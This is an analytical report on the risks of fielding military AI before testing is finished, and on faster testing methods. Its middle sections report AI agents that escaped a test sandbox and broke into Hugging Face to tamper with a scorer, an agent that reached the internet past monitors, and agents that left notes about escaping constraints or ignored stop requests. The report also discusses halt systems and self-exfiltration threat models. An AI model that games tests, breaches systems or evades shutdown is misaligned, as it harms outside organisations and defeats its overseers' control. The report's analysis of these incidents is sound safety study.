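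Danzig sees little and declining benefit in keeping a human in the loop. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based partly on an interview with him, gives the example of a program that wrongly blames Russia for a North Korean cyber attack on the American power grid. A human would still decide whether to retaliate, but the program would have directed that decision at the wrong country. Danzig considers simple error far more likely than a military AI turning hostile.

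Danzig's prediction is easier to fulfil than it sounds, because his "loss of control" includes accidents and sabotage that operators could still stop. He also concedes that nobody can estimate the risks reliably, so his argument cannot show that moving fast is more dangerous than falling behind. The nuclear record supports both sides, since the US military accidentally dropped two nuclear bombs on North Carolina but neither detonated. Danzig uses the protections around nuclear weapons as his model, though he thinks those weapons were easier to control because a bomb cannot copy itself or rewrite its own code.

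His advice most relevant to rapid fielding is that engineers should build in safeguards during design, because once a military depends on a technology, regaining control of it is extremely expensive and perhaps impossible. He also wants the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents, through agreed reporting and common contingency plans. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that there is no AI arms race, but warns that rivals who believe in one may cut corners on testing.

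### Two automated systems answering each other

Danzig compares the danger with the summer of 1914, when each power felt pressure to mobilise before its enemies did. Germany's plans were so intricate that when the Kaiser asked to fight Russia alone, his generals told him it was impossible. Automated systems could compress a similar sequence into minutes. Foreign Policy (2018) warns of a "flash war", similar to the stock market "flash crashes" caused by trading programs that react to prices within microseconds. Regulators installed circuit breakers that halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have nothing equivalent.

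Suppose two navies, Red and Blue, have software that automatically responds to jamming and cyber attacks. Red's software responds with 30 per cent more force than it received, Blue's responds with 10 per cent less, and each response takes two seconds. Every pair of responses multiplies the intensity by 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17. After one minute, or 15 pairs, the exchange is more than ten times as intense as at the start, and a commander may not yet know what started it.

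Blue's testers would have found nothing wrong, because their software always responds with less force than it receives. If Red's software had responded with only 5 per cent more force than it received, the same exchange would have faded to less than half its original strength within the minute. Blue's safety therefore depends on a setting inside Red's software, which Blue cannot test. Blue could install its own circuit breaker, such as requiring a person to approve any response after the fifth automatic one. In this simple model, the exchange would then stop, because Red would have nothing left to respond to. A real commander might not pause, for fear that Red would use the time to attack.

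Human supervision may not help much at this speed. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that oversight fails in realistic conditions when people can intervene but need not approve each action, because the machines leave them too little time and people tend to trust automation. This is roughly what happened to the Patriot crews.

The comparison with financial markets is only partly convincing. Trading programs interact all day and can place almost unlimited orders, whereas missiles take minutes to arrive and ships run out of them. Runaway escalation is more plausible in cyber and electronic warfare, where each side can respond immediately and with few resources. For now, the argument relies on analogies rather than a known case of such escalation between armed forces.

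### The break-in at Hugging Face

Software agents have already exceeded their authority on a large scale. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models in an environment without internet access. According to CNAS, the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred that the answers to the test were there. No human directed them. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so the incident is also evidence about behaviour in the real world.

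METR and the safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents, each running separately, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They seldom seemed to want to deceive people. The agents were willing to break in to cheat on a test, which is different from trying to escape their operators' control.

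The damage was limited. The agents reached some internal datasets and service credentials, and Hugging Face then revoked the credentials. But OpenAI apparently did not know about the intrusion for roughly a week, until Hugging Face described it publicly. OpenAI could presumably have shut the agents down at any point that week if anyone there had known it was necessary. This was loss of control until somebody noticed, even though the agents did not resist.

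eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models under evaluation accessed real organisations. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on a narrow scope for the investigation of the July incident, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the breach extended. OpenAI later said that agents had been using such message boards in training since May.

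### Two pauses and a 35-second halt

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and was still holding its largest planned training run. The company had also isolated risky work more strictly. It admitted that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, and it extended the monitoring to all such training and testing of its more capable models. Staff were to pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. The monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

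A month later, the new arrangements partly failed. On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the public internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the August rule allowed for clearing an alarm.

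*OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, and said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by late October the company had stopped giving frontier models internet access during training.

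OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that the company has since built. The system tracks every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself goes down. A Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), adds that a job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

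The 35 seconds begin only once someone decides to halt the agent. If the September incident happened again, 12 minutes would pass before the alert and three more before a person responded. If that person then took ten minutes to decide, the agent would be online for about 26 minutes, and the halt system would be in use for only the last 35 seconds. The automatic stop therefore matters more than the speed of the halt system, provided the automatic stop works this time.

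Stopping everything when the halt system fails is also easier for a laboratory than for an army. A laboratory loses some computing time, but a cut cable could leave a headquarters without its planning software in the middle of an attack. Military copies of a model may run on ships and at forward bases that a central office cannot always reach. Experts quoted by Stan raise a similar doubt about the "kill switches" that American lawmakers want to require, since large models run in many data centres and their developer may not control all of them.

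### Agents that leave the problem to someone else

The agents at Hugging Face went far beyond their task, but a team of agents can also cause harm because each one keeps too strictly to its own task. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it, as when everyone in a crowd assumes someone else has called an ambulance. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models.

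In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of the 28 cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coders. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

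With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the lone agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for the two weakest models. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A buyer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

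Teams tested the assembled program less often than lone agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. On the sepsis task, lone agents led teams by an average of 24 points, but by only 4 after the researchers adjusted for these behaviours. The same habits appeared on the news task, but they consistently accounted for the gap in only one model.

Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a coding agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's work. The drawback in a military setting is that this gives one agent the broad authority that makes overreach dangerous. A human safety lead would avoid that problem but work more slowly. The study covered only Claude models, used another Claude model to judge the transcripts, and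 included no military tasks. It is good evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of how large it would be in a military headquarters.

### What a hurried unit may not have prepared

Military users have strong reasons to give agents wide access early. CNAS observes in its working paper on misalignment that an intelligence tool is more valuable with more data, a planning tool when it is connected to command systems, and a hacking tool when it has direct internet access. A unit that grants all of this access on the first day will discover the agent's faults when the agent can already do the most damage.

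OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a small internal trial of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company withdrew access and wrote new tests based on those failures. It could do this because few people had the model and none of them depended on it for their survival.

Stopping an agent can also take more steps than a unit expects. Suppose a logistics agent can send email, issue supply orders and book trucks, and it begins sending fuel to the nearest bases because short trips improve its delivery score. Someone has to notice and have the authority to stop it. Technicians must then cancel its access to three systems, and clerks must find and reverse the 400 orders it has already sent. Meanwhile, the unit has to plan deliveries without it. A rehearsal might take an afternoon and would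 reveal, for instance, that nobody on the night shift can cancel the agent's access to the truck bookings. A stop procedure that nobody has tried deserves little confidence, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September even though the company had spent the summer strengthening its safeguards.

A person also has to monitor the system, and the teams behind some of the Pentagon AI projects that GAO examined could not say whether anyone would. A unit can't rely on the supplier to switch a model off, because NSPM-11 does not let a company do so without the government's approval. The Pentagon therefore needs its own people and its own means of halting a model.

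### Could a military system resist being stopped?

Sceptics have good reasons to think the risk of escape is remote. Many military AI tools are narrow; the drone's recogniser, for example, draws boxes on a picture and cannot copy a file. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, large models need specialised computers that an escaped copy would struggle to find, and soldiers can cut the power. Orders also pass through a chain of people. The Defense Science Board took this view in 2012, when it urged the Pentagon to use more autonomy. According to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, the Board used "autonomy" to mean automating particular functions within programmed limits, with human operators supervising every system at some level.

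Later events have weakened another part of the sceptics' case. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* covered a report in which scientists advising the Pentagon saw no sign of a revolution in general-purpose AI. Since then, AI agents have planned and carried out a break-in over several days. If systems no longer lack the skill to escape, the sceptics have to rely on limits to what a system can reach.

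CNAS describes self-exfiltration as the most serious route, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs where its operators can no longer modify it or shut it down. Researchers have seen models try to copy themselves without permission and resist shutdown. A model could also persist without escaping if it helped train its successors and passed on its faults.

Real incidents have stopped short of this. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test. CNAS cites a Reuters report of an OpenAI agent that left notes in the company's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, about escaping internal constraints. That is closer, but still far from surviving a shutdown. Scharre mentions a Meta safety researcher whose agent kept deleting her email after she asked it to stop. Ignoring her message does not show that the agent could have survived someone switching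 off the computer.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a military AI system that kept acting despite attempts to stop it. The CNAS working paper, written to warn about misalignment in national security, cites no misaligned AI in military use. This is mildly reassuring, but armed forces keep many failures secret. Greenblatt has pointed out that companies have less reason to disclose an incident that stays inside their own systems than one that harms outsiders.

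The sceptics' case is weakest for AI agents that carry out cyber attacks. Operators cannot keep such an agent isolated, because it has to reach enemy networks to be useful. The skills it needs for attacks would also let it copy itself elsewhere. For these reasons, CNAS expects that national security users may be the first to face the problem. If an agent copied itself onto an enemy's computers, its operators could not cut the power to them. To remove it, they would have to break into those computers again while the enemy tried to keep them out.

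## Whether AI can make testing faster without making it weaker

Fixing an agent in a laboratory is much easier than hunting for it on enemy computers, and AI can help testers find its faults before it is fielded. AI tools can write, run and mark tests far faster than people, so a shorter schedule need not mean less evidence. Safety, security, cost and logistics also constrain live tests, as DOT&E, the operational test office, noted in its report for fiscal year 2025.

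### A million simulated recalls

A simulator computes what a system would do, given a description of the system and its surroundings. Engineers call the description a digital twin if they keep it matched to one real system. Army testers have built digital models of their vehicle ranges, and told GAO that the models let them run far more repetitions than they can on the ground and include weather that the range doesn't have that day.

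Suppose engineers simulate a million recall orders to an attack drone under jamming, and every one works. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate in the simulator is at most about three in a million. But on the real drone, heavy rain leaves a film of water on the antenna, which makes half of all recall orders fail under jamming. If 5 per cent of missions take place in heavy rain, the true failure rate is 2.5 per cent, more than 8,000 times the simulator's upper limit. Another billion runs would not reveal the problem, because the simulator does not model water on the antenna.

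Three hundred field trials in the same mix of weather would almost certainly reveal the fault. They would probably miss a timing error in the code that loses one recall order in 10,000, but the simulator would expose that error about 100 times if it runs the drone's actual code.

| Fault | Failures in use | Chance that a million simulated recalls reveal it | Chance that 300 field trials reveal it |
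|---|---|---|---|
| Timing error in the code | 1 in 10,000 | Practically 100 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Water on the antenna | 1 in 40 | None | 99.95 per cent |

Field trials can leave out conditions too, and 300 trials in a dry desert would also miss the antenna fault. But real weather and terrain can produce effects that nobody thought to put into a simulator. The V-22 contractor's simulator, for example, did not reproduce the aircraft's loss of control in a fast descent.

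Testers can combine field trials with simulated runs. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much the simulated runs improve an estimate when testers try some scenarios both in reality and in the simulator. The improvement depends on the correlation ρ between the paired results. With n paired trials and k further simulated runs, the variance of the estimated average falls to 1 − ρ²k/(k + n) times its value from the real trials alone. With 300 field trials and a million simulated runs, the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,580 field trials if the correlation is 0.9, but only 400 if it is 0.5. If recall never fails in the simulator, the simulated results cannot correlate with the real failures, and the million runs add nothing.

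In experiments with automated driving and a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues' method needed markedly fewer real samples for the same precision. The saving applies to estimates of average performance, and they stress that rare, severe failures need separate tests. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses simulated results to support physical use also report the gap between simulated and real success rates, with its uncertainty. An official reading about a million simulated runs without a failure would then at least know how well the simulator had predicted the field trials.

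### Years to build the simulator, three weeks to fly the missions

The F-35 fighter's operational testers needed a simulator because no open-air range could reproduce modern air defences in realistic numbers. DOT&E considered the simulator the only place to evaluate the aircraft adequately, apart from combat against a comparable enemy.

The original goal was to fly the simulated missions in 2017, according to The Japan Times (2021), but technical problems delayed them repeatedly. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency, reports that progress sped up after late 2022, when the operational testers began helping to validate the simulator and took over its management. Officials accepted it as realistic enough on 1 September 2023, and pilots had finished all 64 missions by 21 September. A manager who expects a simulator to save time should count the years it may take to build and validate.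 Testers can then use it for many versions of an aircraft or drone, as long as engineers keep checking it against new real-world data.

A simulator can also measure the wrong thing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation, then put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off. Josh Wallin, a CNAS researcher quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, said pilots often ended the test because of the same novel behaviour that had excited developers in simulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes many of these interventions as premature. The program's tactics may have been good, but the simulator could not show that pilots would keep switching it off,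 which would make it of little use in combat.

The Defense Science Board's *Digital Engineering Capability to Automate Testing and Evaluation* (2024) favours as much virtual testing as possible, checked by selected real-world tests. It also lists subjects that still need real-world testing, including electronic warfare, human behaviour and autonomous systems, and all three are involved when soldiers must recall an autonomous drone under jamming.

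### Tests that a machine writes

Automated test generation produces new inputs for a system from its requirements, code or earlier test results. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2026), who have both led the operational test office, describe early tools that write test cases from requirements and trace which parts of a system depend on which. If a drone's warhead must disarm 20 minutes after launch, an AI model can quickly write tests for 19 minutes 59 seconds, for a clock that jumps backwards, and for a power cut in the twelfth minute. Engineers can rerun these tests overnight after each code change, which gives them more evidence in less time.

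A tool that generates tests from requirements can miss problems that the requirements don't anticipate. If they assume that a system runs for a few hours at a time, the tool may never test it for four days straight, and tests limited to a few hours would have missed the Patriot's clock error. Some of the time savings that people quote also come from work other than testing. Schmidt and Guertin cite an Army tool that drafts acquisition documents to 80 per cent completion in minutes instead of weeks, but drafting documents faster does not help testers find defects.

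Better evidence comes from research on how to search for failures. *SimFusion* (2026) compared ways of testing automated driving systems. A crude, fast simulator ran the most tests and found the fewest failures, while a detailed, slow one ran far fewer tests and found more. Using a surrogate, a statistical model that estimates test results with little computation, researchers found up to 12 times as many failures as with the crude simulator, from a similar number of tests. If managers report only how many tests a programme has run, the least useful method could look like the best one.

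*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses a cheap substitute, such as a simulator, to decide which expensive tests to run on the target system. The program looks for scenarios unlike those already tested and runs them on the substitute. It then corrects the substitute's results using the few test results from the target system so far, and picks scenarios where the corrected results predict failure. After each batch of tests on the target system, it updates its predictions and chooses again.

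Across driving, robot-arm and four-legged-robot tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives from the same number of target tests. But in two of the four tasks the "target" was a simulation, so the gain for military hardware in mud and dust is unknown. Tests chosen because the system is likely to fail them also cannot be used directly to estimate how often it will fail in ordinary use. Three failures in 100 adversarial tests may correspond to one failure in 10,000 missions, or to one in 50 if the enemy looks for the same weaknesses.

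### When one model tests another

Somebody also has to decide whether each result was right. If a person has to do this for each of a million generated pictures, generating them no longer saves time, so developers are tempted to use a second AI model to check the first. But a model trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

For example, a recogniser might make 100 errors in a large test, and a second model might have caught 90 per cent of such errors in earlier tests. At that rate, the second model would miss 10. But perhaps 60 of the 100 errors involve vehicles under snow, which were missing from both models' training photographs, and the second model catches only a tenth of those. It would then miss 54 of the snow errors and four of the other 40, or 58 in all. Its earlier tests could have produced a good record because they also lacked snow.

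The same can happen with code. Suppose a model writes both the warhead timer and its tests, but misreads the requirement, so both count the 20 minutes from when the warhead arms instead of from launch. The timer will pass every test despite the error.

A similar model is still useful for finding faults. If it flags a picture as mislabelled, a person can look at the picture and decide whether the label is wrong. If it flags nothing, that is much weaker evidence that the labels are right. To measure how weak, testers can plant errors in cases where they know the correct answer from another source, such as photographs of vehicles they parked themselves, and count how many the second model catches in each condition.

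### What a proof can cover

An ordinary test examines one case, whereas a formal proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. Engineers first write the requirement as an exact statement, called a specification, such as "the arming signal is off whenever more than 20 minutes have passed since launch". They then prove mathematically that no run of the program can violate it, and a small checking program verifies each step. Writing proofs is laborious, so AI could save a lot of time by writing them. Engineers would not have to trust the AI, because a sound checker rejects any faulty proof.

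Proving software correct has worked for military systems. In the 2010s, engineers in DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme rebuilt the software of an uncrewed Boeing helicopter around a small operating-system core that researchers had proved correct. Hired attackers who already had access to another part of the onboard computer could not reach the flight controls.

A proof can't cover a requirement that nobody wrote down, and it relies on assumptions about the hardware. If the drone's clock runs slow, the warhead may still be armed after 21 minutes even though the proof is correct, so engineers still have to test the real clock in heat, cold and vibration.

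This method suits the drone's flight code because engineers can state exactly what the code must do, such as never command a speed above a set limit. The recogniser's specification would have to be something like "output 'tank' whenever the picture shows a tank". To prove that the recogniser meets it, somebody would have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a tank, including a tank half hidden by a barn or covered by a net. Nobody knows how to write that definition, so engineers train a network on examples instead.

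Engineers can prove narrower facts about a network. For a given photograph, they may be able to prove that the label stays the same as long as each pixel's brightness changes by less than 1 per cent. But a camouflage net changes the picture far more than that, and the proof could hold even if the label is wrong.

Testers can also prove properties of the code around the network, for example that the drone cannot release a missile without a soldier's signal, whatever the recogniser reports. Richard and colleagues include such enforceable constraints among the narrower claims that testers may be able to support about AI agents. The proof would not, however, stop a soldier from approving a strike on a bus.

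### Carrying evidence to the next version

When a new version arrives, testers can save time by repeating only the tests whose results might have changed. An assurance case helps them identify these tests. It contains claims about the system, evidence for each claim, and an argument connecting the two.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a method for assuring AI systems at the Pentagon, where several of them work in the chief AI office. Developers start from the claim that the system will achieve its purpose, within a defined scope, without unacceptable risk. They break this into smaller claims and attach evidence from existing safety, security and performance tests, so that offices do not demand tests that have already been done. They also plan how to monitor the system and when to reassess it.

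For the attack drone, one claim might be that a mechanical timer disarms the warhead, and another that the recogniser finds 90 per cent of vehicles in snow. If the recogniser is retrained, the evidence about the timer still holds, but the snow results are out of date. A third claim, that soldiers notice the recogniser's mistakes, also needs new evidence, because the new version may make different mistakes.

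The danger is assuming that the parts don't affect each other. If the new recogniser uses more computing power and delays the processing of recall orders, the old recall trials no longer apply, even though the recall code hasn't changed. An AI tool could search the design for such connections, but engineers should also repeat a few recall trials on the complete drone.

Kapusta and colleagues expect most of the time saving to come from clear and consistent requirements, which is plausible but has not been measured. The framework also lets each programme choose its methods and acceptable level of risk, so a hurried manager could fill a well-organised assurance case with weak evidence. Richard and colleagues suggest defining the conditions under which evidence expires and making somebody responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Expiry conditions matter particularly for agents whose memory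 changes between updates.

### Evidence gathered in use

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects wartime AI updates to arrive within hours or days. At a CNAS event, he said that central test facilities cannot check them all and suggested that units might have their own qualified AI testers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. These testers would see local weather, enemy tricks and users' habits that a central laboratory could not reproduce.

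Software that continuously monitors an AI system can count unusual inputs and falling confidence scores, but it usually cannot count wrong answers because someone has to establish the right ones first. A unit under fire may never learn whether a destroyed vehicle was a launcher or a bus.

Even with good records, a warning can come late. Suppose a recogniser labels 500 objects a day and analysts can check 20 of them. An enemy decoy then raises its error rate from 1 to 3 per cent. In ten days the analysts check 200 labels and should find about six errors instead of the usual two. If they raise the alarm only once they have found six errors, to avoid frequent false alarms, they have only about a 55 per cent chance of raising it by the tenth day. By then the recogniser has made about 100 more errors than usual.

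Monitoring is valuable because some evidence can be gathered only in use, but it detects errors only after they happen. It suits a supply-planning tool, whose mistakes clerks can reverse, much better than a tool that selects targets. The Federation of American Scientists memo found no consensus on how often to retest a fielded model and recommends that the Pentagon study intervals based on risk.

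### How far Pentagon policy has come

Some of the easiest ways to speed up testing need no AI. In a December 2025 study, GAO criticised the policies behind most weapons spending after comparing them with four practices of leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test repeatedly, ask users for feedback, and use digital twins and digital threads (linked records of a product's design and test data). Pentagon policies for software and urgent purchases included parts of these practices.

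GAO also examined eight programmes. Officials in nearly half had not consulted testers when drawing up the acquisition strategy, and none of the test plans GAO reviewed addressed using digital twins and threads to support iterative development. Such omissions can cause delays later. Air Force testers said it had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation to get models and data from a contractor. They also said that testers had traditionally withheld findings until they had signed the final report, so engineers started repairs late. The Pentagon could remove both delays without giving up any test evidence.

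The study does not establish how much time the four practices would save. The Pentagon asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings of its recommendations, and GAO replied that the Pentagon should weigh the costs itself. The F-35 shows how frequent releases can go wrong. From 2018 its managers aimed to deliver new software every six months. According to DOT&E, one release needed 12 test builds instead of the planned four and took about 13 months. The final packages received little or no testing before fielding, and combat units found many of the faults. The problem was a schedule that left too little time to test each increment, not the repeated testing that GAO recommends.

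In March 2026, GAO reported that most of the policy revisions it had recommended were due between the end of 2026 and January 2028. The Navy rejected a recommendation to require formal agreements on continuing user feedback. It plans instead to advise managers to invite fleet representatives to test-planning teams.

### Which stages can go faster now

Software verification can safely go much faster, because computers can run generated tests overnight and check proofs even if their author is unreliable. Developmental testing can go faster where engineers have compared the simulator with real results. The case for speeding up operational testing is weaker, because its purpose is to find what designers and programmers did not expect.

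| Stage | What can go faster on present evidence | What still needs physical trials or real users |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Searching for failures in a validated simulator, and rerunning stored images | New field data, and paired trials to check the simulator |
| Software verification | Generated tests, repeated tests and proofs of exact requirements | Runs on the real computer, radio and clock |
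| Operational testing | Choosing scenarios and analysing results | Ordinary soldiers, live jamming, dirt and a human opponent |
| Live-fire testing | Planning shots and analysing damage | Firing real munitions at realistic targets |
| Safety certification | Reusing evidence about parts that a change cannot affect | Trials of recall and disarming on the complete weapon |
| Monitoring after release | Collecting records and flagging unusual inputs | People who establish what the system got wrong |

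Automation can shorten the preparation for a field trial, but testers still have to wait for rain and for soldiers to become tired over a full shift.

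## When fielding early is worth the risk

While testers wait for rain so they can test new equipment in it, units go without that equipment, and some soldiers may die as a result. Accident reports don't include those deaths, so the histories of the Osprey and the Patriot give a one-sided picture of the risks of fielding early.

### Trucks ordered before their tests were finished

In the mid-2000s, roadside bombs caused most American casualties in Iraq. The MRAP (mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle) is a tall armoured truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below. Marine commanders urgently requested better protection in February 2005. *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan, 2009), a GAO testimony, reports that the Marine Corps first responded with armoured Humvees and took 21 months to order the first 144 MRAPs.

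After that the programme moved fast. The Corps ordered four vehicles from each of nine makers for a first round of armour and driving tests, which began in March 2007. It dropped one maker that could not deliver in time and another whose vehicles missed the minimum requirements. It then ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began and thousands more before testing ended. By May 2008 the makers had delivered 9,121 vehicles.

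This was compressed fielding by overlap, and Sullivan judged it a success, which he credited partly to proven technology and a short list of requirements. It also helped that the Corps tested the armour early and left subjects such as lightning strikes and decontamination until later. Most of the lost time had come before testing began. An internal Marine Corps study, described in 6abc's *Study* (2008), blamed "gross mismanagement" for the delay and said that hundreds of Marines had been killed or injured because of it.

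The number of lives saved is much less certain. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2007), a speaker pressing for faster deliveries said that roadside bombs had killed 309 Americans so far that year, and estimated that 207 to 247 of them would have lived if they had been in MRAPs. The Pentagon later estimated that the trucks had saved as many as 40,000 lives, then cut its figure to a little over 2,000 for Afghanistan, as USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* reports.

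Two economists, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), doubted that there was much benefit at all. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, they followed about a fifth of the Army's battalions in one theatre for 71 months and compared each unit's deaths with the vehicles it had. Replacing light vehicles with medium-armoured ones, at $170,000 each, saved lives in infantry units. Replacing the medium-armoured vehicles with the heaviest type, at $600,000 each, made no appreciable further difference. The Pentagon cleared the results for release only with the vehicles' names disguised, but Breaking Defense (2012) identifies the heaviest type as the MRAP.

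Franz Gayl, a civilian Marine Corps official, objected that Rohlfs and Sullivan's choice of data and controls was biased against the MRAP, and preferred to count deaths per attack. They replied that his measure ignores how the vehicles change when, where and how attacks happen. Both sides may be partly right. A soldier whose truck hits a bomb is surely better off in an MRAP, but total deaths also depend on where units drive and which vehicles they leave behind. In armoured and cavalry units, deaths rose after the MRAPs arrived, apparently because crews used them in place of heavier tracked vehicles, an effect that blast tests would not have shown. The heaviest MRAPs also arrived during a fairly quiet period, when there were fewer deaths to prevent, and the economists thought these trucks might have been worth the money in heavier fighting.

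The trucks also created a new danger because they were top-heavy. By July 2008, when close to 7,000 were in use, rollovers had killed five people (Associated Press, *Mine-resistant vehicles vulnerable to rollovers*, 2008). That June, three soldiers drowned when their truck rolled into a canal. Production eventually reached nearly 28,000 vehicles (Parrish, *Biden, Carter Applaud Team MRAP as Production Ends*, 2012), so the final toll was presumably higher. Even ten times as many deaths would be well below the estimated 207 lives lost to waiting in a few months of 2007. If that estimate is roughly right, sending the trucks early was correct despite the deaths from rollovers.

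### Aircraft that nobody is sitting in

The United States sent the Predator, a reconnaissance drone, to the Balkans in 1995, about a year after its first flight, and lost two that August. In October 2001 the operational test office reported that the Predator was neither operationally effective nor suitable, and within days armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan. The Pentagon's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Reliability Study* (2003) put the drone's rate of serious mishaps at about 32 per 100,000 flight hours, roughly ten times that of the F-16 fighter.

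An air force would ground a crewed aircraft with such a record. The Predator had no one aboard, so a crash usually meant a financial loss and a gap in coverage, and commanders badly wanted the pictures it sent back. The test office's verdict may have been accurate without being a good reason to keep the drone at home. Arming the drone added the risk that its remote crew would misread the picture and fire at the wrong people, which the loss rate does not measure.

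Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system before 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. Steckler, a former Army aviator, interviewed people with experience at the front. One soldier told him that nobody worries when a drone turns out badly and that "we simply stop using it."

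The economics support fielding AI guidance early. A Ukrainian firm sells a guidance module for about $300, and Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If a drone costs $500, the cost per drone that reaches its target falls from about $3,300 at a 15 per cent success rate to about $1,070 at 75 per cent, including the module. So the module is worth buying even if it fails one time in four. A pilot has normally picked the target before the module takes over.

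Steckler limits the argument to cheap drones that people operate. Fully autonomous systems are still rare in Ukraine, partly because humans outperform them, and the country trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Quick approval also works only if someone notices failures and can buy something else. American Switchblade drones did poorly against jamming at the Ukrainian front because their early testing had not covered it. They cost around $100,000 each, which is too expensive for a unit to simply discard them.

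### A fast start and a slow finish

Programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast route, are supposed to finish within five years. In its July 2026 assessment, GAO concluded that these programmes were not delivering usable equipment faster. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes it examined started with immature technologies. Nine that began with several immature technologies made only limited progress on them.

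GAO considers a technology mature once a prototype has worked in a realistic environment. The F-15EX fighter, an update of an aircraft with decades of service, met that standard at the start and reached full production within five years. New engines for the B-52 bomber are now due 14 years after that programme joined the fast acquisition route. The XM30 infantry vehicle's managers did not list its critical technologies until seven years after it joined.

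With both MRAPs and the F-15EX, officials saved time by choosing systems that already worked, so there were fewer problems left to find in testing. That shortcut isn't available for a new kind of AI agent. But slow programmes don't necessarily produce anything better. GAO also describes a satellite control system on which the Air Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion before its own acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

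Newer companies say they can avoid this by building quickly and failing often. Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, has had well-publicised failures. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running its software had rejected their instructions and stopped during a Navy exercise off California that May. Sailors warned afterwards of safety violations and a risk to life. The newspaper also reported that a ground test had damaged the engine of the company's Fury jet drone and that a test of its drone interceptor had started a brush fire. Reuters had reported in August 2025 that in other Navy trials one drone boat stalled and a second hit it and ran over its deck. In another incident, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water.

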